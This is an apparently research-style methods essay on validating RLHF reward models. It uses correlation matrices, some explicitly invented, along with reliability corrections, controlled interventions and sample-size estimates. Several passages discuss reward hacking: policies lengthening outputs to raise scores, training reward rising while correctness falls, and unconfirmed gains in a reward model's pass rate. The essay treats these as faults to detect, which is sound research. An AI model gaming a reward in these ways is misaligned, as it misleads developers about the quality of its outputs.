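In method A, the developers sample summaries once from the starting policy, without training it, and score them with every reward. Experts who have read the full posts mark the better summary in each pair, and so do raters who get 30 seconds, so each reward has two accuracy figures. In method B, the developers train a fresh copy of the policy on each reward and measure all three gains on new posts.

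Razin and colleagues used both measures of optimizability. Frick and colleagues and Malik and colleagues each compared accuracy on fixed outputs with results after training. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) combines the two methods for robots. The researchers found it impractical to run reinforcement learning on every version of a reward model, so they also tested the versions on 250 recorded task attempts that people had graded for partial success.

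The choice of fixed outputs strongly affects how well a reward model's accuracy on them predicts the results of training with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained one starting policy with each of 17 reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy on two benchmarks. Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in results, while accuracy on CARE explained more than 60 per cent.

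Two sound measures of one property can also disagree because they cover different parts of its range. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) gives the example of two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one only below. Both measure temperature, but the correlation between their readings is only about 0.45 in absolute value. A reward's accuracy on ordinary summaries may likewise be a poor guide to its accuracy on the better or stranger summaries that appear after training. The fixed set should therefore include some outputs from stronger models and from policies that have already been trained.

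The gains in method B also depend on the scale of each reward's scores. If one reward's scores are always twice another's, its gain in training reward is twice as large even when both policies change equally. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of that reward's scores under the starting policy removes this effect.

A reward that barely moves the policy produces almost no gain in correctness, even if it ranks every summary perfectly, so the measure of fidelity partly measures optimizability. The developers should therefore record correctness and approval twice, once after the same number of training steps for every reward and once when every policy has drifted equally far from its starting point. The comparison at equal steps shows how much each reward achieves with the same amount of training, and the one at equal drift is the fairer test of fidelity.

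### An invented matrix

The numbers in this matrix are invented. Each is a correlation across candidate rewards after the same number of training steps, except the reliabilities, which are in parentheses. Correlations between two measures of the same property are in italics.

| | A-T | A-F | A-P | B-T | B-F | B-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A-T** | (0.95) | | | | | |
| **A-F** | 0.20 | (0.85) | | | | |
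| **A-P** | 0.30 | 0.35 | (0.80) | | | |
| **B-T** | *0.80* | 0.20 | 0.40 | (0.90) | | |
| **B-F** | 0.30 | *0.60* | 0.30 | 0.45 | (0.75) | |
| **B-P** | 0.50 | 0.25 | *0.65* | 0.70 | 0.40 | (0.70) |

The italic values are well above zero, so the measures of each property converge. Each italic value is also higher than the correlations between different properties measured by different methods. The smallest gap is for approval, which has an italic value of 0.65, compared with a correlation of 0.50 between reward variance and the gain in approval.

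Approval fails the harder same-method test because the gain in approval correlates more strongly with the gain in training reward (0.70) than with the offline measure of approval (0.65). The developers could predict which summarizer people will like at least as well from the rise in training reward as from how well the reward agreed with people beforehand. They therefore can't treat approval after training as separate evidence that the summaries are good. Optimizability passes the test (0.80 against 0.70), and so does fidelity (0.60 against 0.45).

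The correlations between properties also depend on the method. Fidelity and approval are the most correlated pair on fixed outputs, at 0.35, but the least correlated after training, at 0.40. The average correlation between different properties rises from 0.28 on fixed outputs to 0.52 after training, probably because all three gains come from the same training run, so a reward that hardly trains the policy scores low on all three.

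### Correcting for unreliability

The gain in approval has the lowest reliability because it depends on a limited number of verdicts. Suppose each policy's approval rate comes from 250 timed verdicts, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across policies. With rates near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the reliability is 25/(25 + 10), or about 0.71. Reaching 0.90 would take about 900 verdicts per policy.

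Spearman's correction raises the correlation between the two measures of approval to $0.65/\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.70}$, or 0.87, and the correlation between the gains in approval and training reward to $0.70/\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.70}$, or 0.88. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01, but approval still fails because the first correlation is still lower than the second.

The gain in approval appears in both correlations, so its reliability cannot change which is larger, but the reliabilities of the other two measures can. If the offline measure of approval had a reliability of 0.70 instead of 0.80, its corrected correlation would be 0.93 and approval would pass. The developers therefore need to measure that reliability, for instance by having a second group of raters judge the same pairs.

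A corrected correlation of 0.88 is high, so passing by a small margin wouldn't settle much anyway. Rönkkö and Cho recommend judging the correlation by the upper end of its 95 per cent interval. Below 0.8 they see no evidence of a problem, from 0.8 to 0.9 a marginal one, from 0.9 to 1 a moderate one, and from 1 upwards a severe one. With 50 rewards, the interval for 0.88 would run from about 0.66 to 1.03 if the reliabilities were known exactly. Its upper end is above 1, so by this guideline the data could not separate approval from reward gain.

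Measuring both gains on the same training run also violates the correction's assumption that their errors are unrelated, because a lucky run can raise training reward and approval together. To avoid this, the developers can train on each reward twice with different random seeds, then measure the gain in training reward on one run and the gain in approval on the other. If the correlation drops sharply, much of the original correlation came from luck in individual runs.

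### Changing one thing at a time

Correlations can't show what causes a score to change, and a pool of rewards may not contain the combination needed to distinguish two explanations. Developers can create that combination by altering one thing, then check that only the expected measures change.

| Change | What should move | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the scores but keep their order | Reward variance and the gain in training reward fall | Accuracy, agreement with timed raters |
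| Add a bonus for length | Outputs get longer, and accuracy falls where the better output is shorter | Correctness and approval should not rise |
| Show raters the full source | Both measures of approval may change | Both measures of optimizability and fidelity |
| Change a fact but keep the style | The reward's score and the experts' grade fall | Length, tone and readability |

**Compressing the scores** is the one intervention that researchers have already carried out in nearly this form. Razin and colleagues compressed a reward on half of their prompts. Accuracy and the winner in best-of-N stay exactly the same. The gains in correctness and approval after a fixed number of steps will be smaller because the policy hardly moves.

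At equal drift, the gains should be about the same as before. But dividing every score by ten has the same effect on RLHF's ideal end point as multiplying the drift penalty $\beta$ by ten, so the policy may never drift far enough for the comparison unless the developers also lower $\beta$. If compression changes nothing, the training method is probably rescaling the scores, as GRPO usually does. Raw variance is then a poor measure of optimizability for that method.

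**Adding a bonus for length.** Suppose a reward's scores for summaries of one post have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the summaries' lengths have a standard deviation of 10 words. A bonus of 0.04 per word then has a standard deviation of 0.4. If length and score are unrelated, adding the bonus raises the reward's variance from 0.25 to 0.41, so the reward appears more optimizable. But a summary that should score 0.3 higher than another now scores lower if the other is eight words longer. If approval rises after training on this reward and correctness doesn't, the raters are probably responding to length.

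The bonus also helps to interpret unaltered rewards. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making outputs longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Developers could compare how much outputs lengthen under a suspect reward with how much they lengthen under bonuses of known size. Another useful control is a scorer that ranks answers only by length. Frick and colleagues included one in their benchmark, and it picked the correct answer 46 per cent of the time on average and only 31 per cent of the time for code.

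To measure how judging conditions affect approval, the developers show the same summaries to four groups of raters, with or without the full post and with 30 seconds or unlimited time. The reward, policy and outputs stay the same, so optimizability and fidelity can't change, and any difference in approval comes from the judging conditions. Using four groups separates the effect of time from the effect of seeing the full post, which comparing only hurried raters with careful readers would mix together.

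A better questionnaire could show whether a single click combines several opinions. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed 13 questions, with a six-question short form, in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* and tested them on two groups of 607 and 259 people. The questions distinguish whether a system seems to understand what matters to the user from whether its actions reflect it. The scale could serve as a third measure of approval, but not as a measure of fidelity, because, as the researchers point out, users can judge only the behaviour they observe.

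An editor changes one fact in a summary but keeps the style, for example by replacing "the tenant broke a window" with "the landlord broke a window." A faithful reward should give the edited summary a lower score. The editor also rewords a summary without altering any facts, which should leave the score about the same. Malik and colleagues came close to the first kind of edit when they instructed language models to make subtle factual errors. They kept an answer only when two other models independently agreed on whether it was accurate.

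Frick and colleagues object to artificial errors in general because such errors may not resemble the mistakes models make in training. This is a good reason to also keep the expert-checked pairs of natural outputs. But natural outputs that differ in accuracy usually differ in length and tone too, so only the edited pairs can show that the fact itself changed the score.

Edits and rater conditions can also work even for a single reward, because their precision depends on the number of outputs. With 200 edited summaries, the developers can estimate to within about 7 percentage points how often a reward detects the change.

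### Repeating the measurements during training

A matrix from one short run may not hold for a longer one, because the ranking of two rewards can reverse. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-N, $d(a - bd)$, shows how. The fast reward in the earlier invented example has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. An invented slower reward that goes wrong less quickly, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, starts behind it but overtakes it as $d$ grows.

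| Drift $d$ | Gain in intended reward, fast reward | Gain in intended reward, slower reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Developers who stopped at a drift of 1 would choose the wrong reward for any longer run. Across many rewards, the correlation between gains in training reward and gains in correctness could start positive and later turn negative. A single matrix that averaged over both periods might show no relationship.

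The developers should therefore save each policy at three or more points in training and build a separate matrix for each point. At least one point should lie beyond the training they plan to use, since a later decline would show up there. Saved policies from the same run don't count as extra rewards, because they are closely related.

*SeekJudge* (2026) trains agents that operate computers and compares two measures of their improvement over 75 training steps: the rise in the pass rate according to the reward model, $\Delta J$, and the rise according to rule-based checks on the same attempts, $\Delta G$. The difference, $\Delta J - \Delta G$, is the part of the improvement that the checks don't confirm. If the reward model's pass rate rises by 20 points and the checked rate by 8, 12 points are unconfirmed. The checks can also be wrong, but a difference that keeps growing is a good reason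 to stop and read the outputs.

### From results to a diagnosis

Different faults produce different patterns in the measurements. The first six rows of this table apply to a single reward, and the last applies to the whole matrix. The explanations are starting points for further checks, since more than one can be true at once.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is high, but variance and all three gains are low | The reward is right but too flat for this policy | Stretch the scores and train again |
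| Training reward and approval rise, but correctness does not | Raters respond to something else, or correctness had no room to rise | Train directly on correctness, and show raters the source |
| Correctness rises and then falls while the training reward keeps rising | Overoptimization | Have experts label outputs from after the peak |
| Accuracy is low, but correctness rises | The starting policy supplied the improvement, or the fixed pairs were unsuitable | Train on a coin-toss reward, and test accuracy on new pairs |
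| Correctness rises, but approval falls | The results are right but unpopular, or the experts missed something | Ask raters who have seen the source for their reasons |
| Correctness falls on changed tasks, and the reward gives the bad outputs low scores | The policy learned a different goal | Vary the training tasks |
| All three gains correlate strongly | The gains share a run, a grader or an effect of training speed | Use separate seeds and graders, and compare at equal drift |

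The second row is the easiest to misread, as the dispute over Wen and colleagues' reading task showed. Before blaming the raters, developers should confirm that the policy and the reward model received enough information to do the task. A good test is to train directly on correctness. If correctness still doesn't rise, its failure to rise under the original reward is only weak evidence that the raters were at fault.

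For the last row, the new grader should come from a different developer. Contreras had language models rate only replies from other providers' models, so that no model could favour its own family. The same precaution makes sense when one language model provides the reward and another grades the results.

### How many rewards a matrix needs

Nearly all published comparisons have too few rewards for this kind of analysis. The table shows the 95 per cent interval around an observed correlation of 0.65, the convergent value for approval in the invented matrix.

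| Number of unrelated rewards | 95 per cent interval around 0.65 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.34 to 0.96 |
| 9 | −0.02 to 0.92 |
| 17 | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.45 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.52 to 0.75 |
| 250 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

Razin and colleagues used six rewards in their main experiment, and Frick and colleagues used nine. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17, partly because they used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and performance after training, but with nine rewards the interval around that figure runs from 0.22 to 0.95.

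Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, used simulations to find the sample size after which a correlation estimate usually stays close to the true value. To stay within 0.10 of it with 80 per cent confidence, an estimate needs about 104 cases when the true correlation is 0.6 and about 212 when it is 0.3. (This tolerance is in ordinary correlation units, not the transformed units the paper describes, because the original code had a misplaced parenthesis, which nicebread corrected in *corEvol*.) Correlations corrected for measurement error need more cases, about 490 in typical studies according to *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019).

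Comparing two correlations is even harder. The developers would need about 750 unrelated rewards to find a statistically significant difference between 0.70 and 0.65, using a standard test for correlations that share a measure. No realistic study could therefore show that approval correlates more strongly with reward gain than with the offline measure of approval. The developers can say only that they have failed to distinguish the two correlations. Larger differences require fewer rewards, and about 55 would be enough to distinguish 0.65 from 0.40, the correlation between the gains in approval and correctness.

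These numbers assume that the rewards are unrelated. If 50 rewards came from ten families of five, and rewards in the same family correlated at 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 17 unrelated rewards, according to the formula for clustered samples. The developers should resample whole families when they calculate intervals, as Desai and colleagues did with models.

The pool should also vary in quality without depending on a few extremes. If every candidate is a strong reward model, the restricted range will lower the correlations. If the developers add several worthless rewards, almost every measure will separate them from the rest and all the correlations will rise. Coin-toss and length-only rewards are useful as controls, but they belong outside the matrix.

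### What it would cost

Training is the largest expense. Most of the PPO runs in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* used 32 H800 processors for about 48 hours each, or 1,536 processor-hours. At that rate, two runs for each of 50 rewards would take about 154,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $307,000 if renting a processor cost $2 an hour. Short runs with a small summarizer would cost much less, and saving policies at several points during training adds almost nothing to the cost.

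Human judgement also takes a lot of time. At three minutes per judgement, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, 250 judgements take 12.5 hours. Repeating this for 50 rewards at three points in training would take 1,875 hours. Experts would also have to check correctness, although a program can do this for some tasks.

Smaller judges can reduce the computation needed for the reward itself. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, read judgements from the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model instead of having it write them out. On science questions, this judge matched the reference labels better than an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. When used as the reward, it raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the larger judge, which took 10.7 times as long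 to score the outputs.

A developer who can't run the full matrix can work in stages. The measurements on fixed outputs and the edits are practical for every reward. Best-of-N is a reasonable next step, because the developer generates the candidate outputs once and uses each reward to select from the same set, as in Malik and colleagues' comparison. It can provide another measure of fidelity and of approval, but not of optimizability.

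The developers can then limit training to perhaps a dozen rewards that differ widely on the earlier measures, since choosing only the best would hide the relationships they want to study. A dozen is too few for a trustworthy matrix, so at this scale they should rely mainly on the interventions. Three runs each for a reward, its compressed version and its version with a length bonus make nine runs, or about 13,800 processor-hours at the rate above. These runs take less than a tenth of the processor time needed for the full matrix, and they test directly whether the measures respond as they should.

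In either case, the developers should write down what they expect before they see the results. Wang and colleagues recorded their hypotheses before each stage of their benchmark audit. But they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, and nobody had independently dated their notes, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

### Tasks that no expert can check

The most serious objection to this design is that it needs expert-checked answers, which are hardest to get where a wrong reward would matter most. An expert can check a two-sentence summary against the post it summarizes, but there may be no one who can say with confidence which of two long research plans is better.

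One partial solution is to use a trusted judge as a stand-in for human labels and check a sample of its work. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels as their reference, while stating that these were not human ground truth. They audited 100 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9 per cent of individual criteria, weighted by importance, and on 48 of 50 comparisons between responses. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities, such as completeness and clarity. With a sample of only 50, the true rate of agreement on comparisons could be as low as about 87 per cent.

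Even a small error rate in the stand-in can mislead if the reward shares its errors. Suppose the stand-in is wrong on 4 per cent of pairs and a reward is wrong on 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, the reward's measured accuracy will be about 78 per cent, slightly below the true 80. If the reward's errors include all of the stand-in's, its measured accuracy will be 84 per cent. A reward that shares the stand-in's errors therefore looks better than an equally accurate one that doesn't. On the hardest tasks, the human auditors may share those errors too.

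Planted errors avoid part of this problem. A person who reverses the conclusion of a correct argument knows which version is worse, even if they could not have written the argument. The developers can start with solved problems, plant increasingly subtle errors in the solutions, and find where the raters stop noticing the errors and the reward stops scoring the flawed versions lower. This tests only for the kinds of mistakes that somebody has thought to plant, and success on solved problems may not carry over to unsolved ones.

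Where no credible stand-in exists, the developers should leave the fidelity measurements blank rather than fill them with approval ratings. They could still report that a reward trains the policy and that people like the results under stated conditions, but they would have no measurement showing that the results are right.
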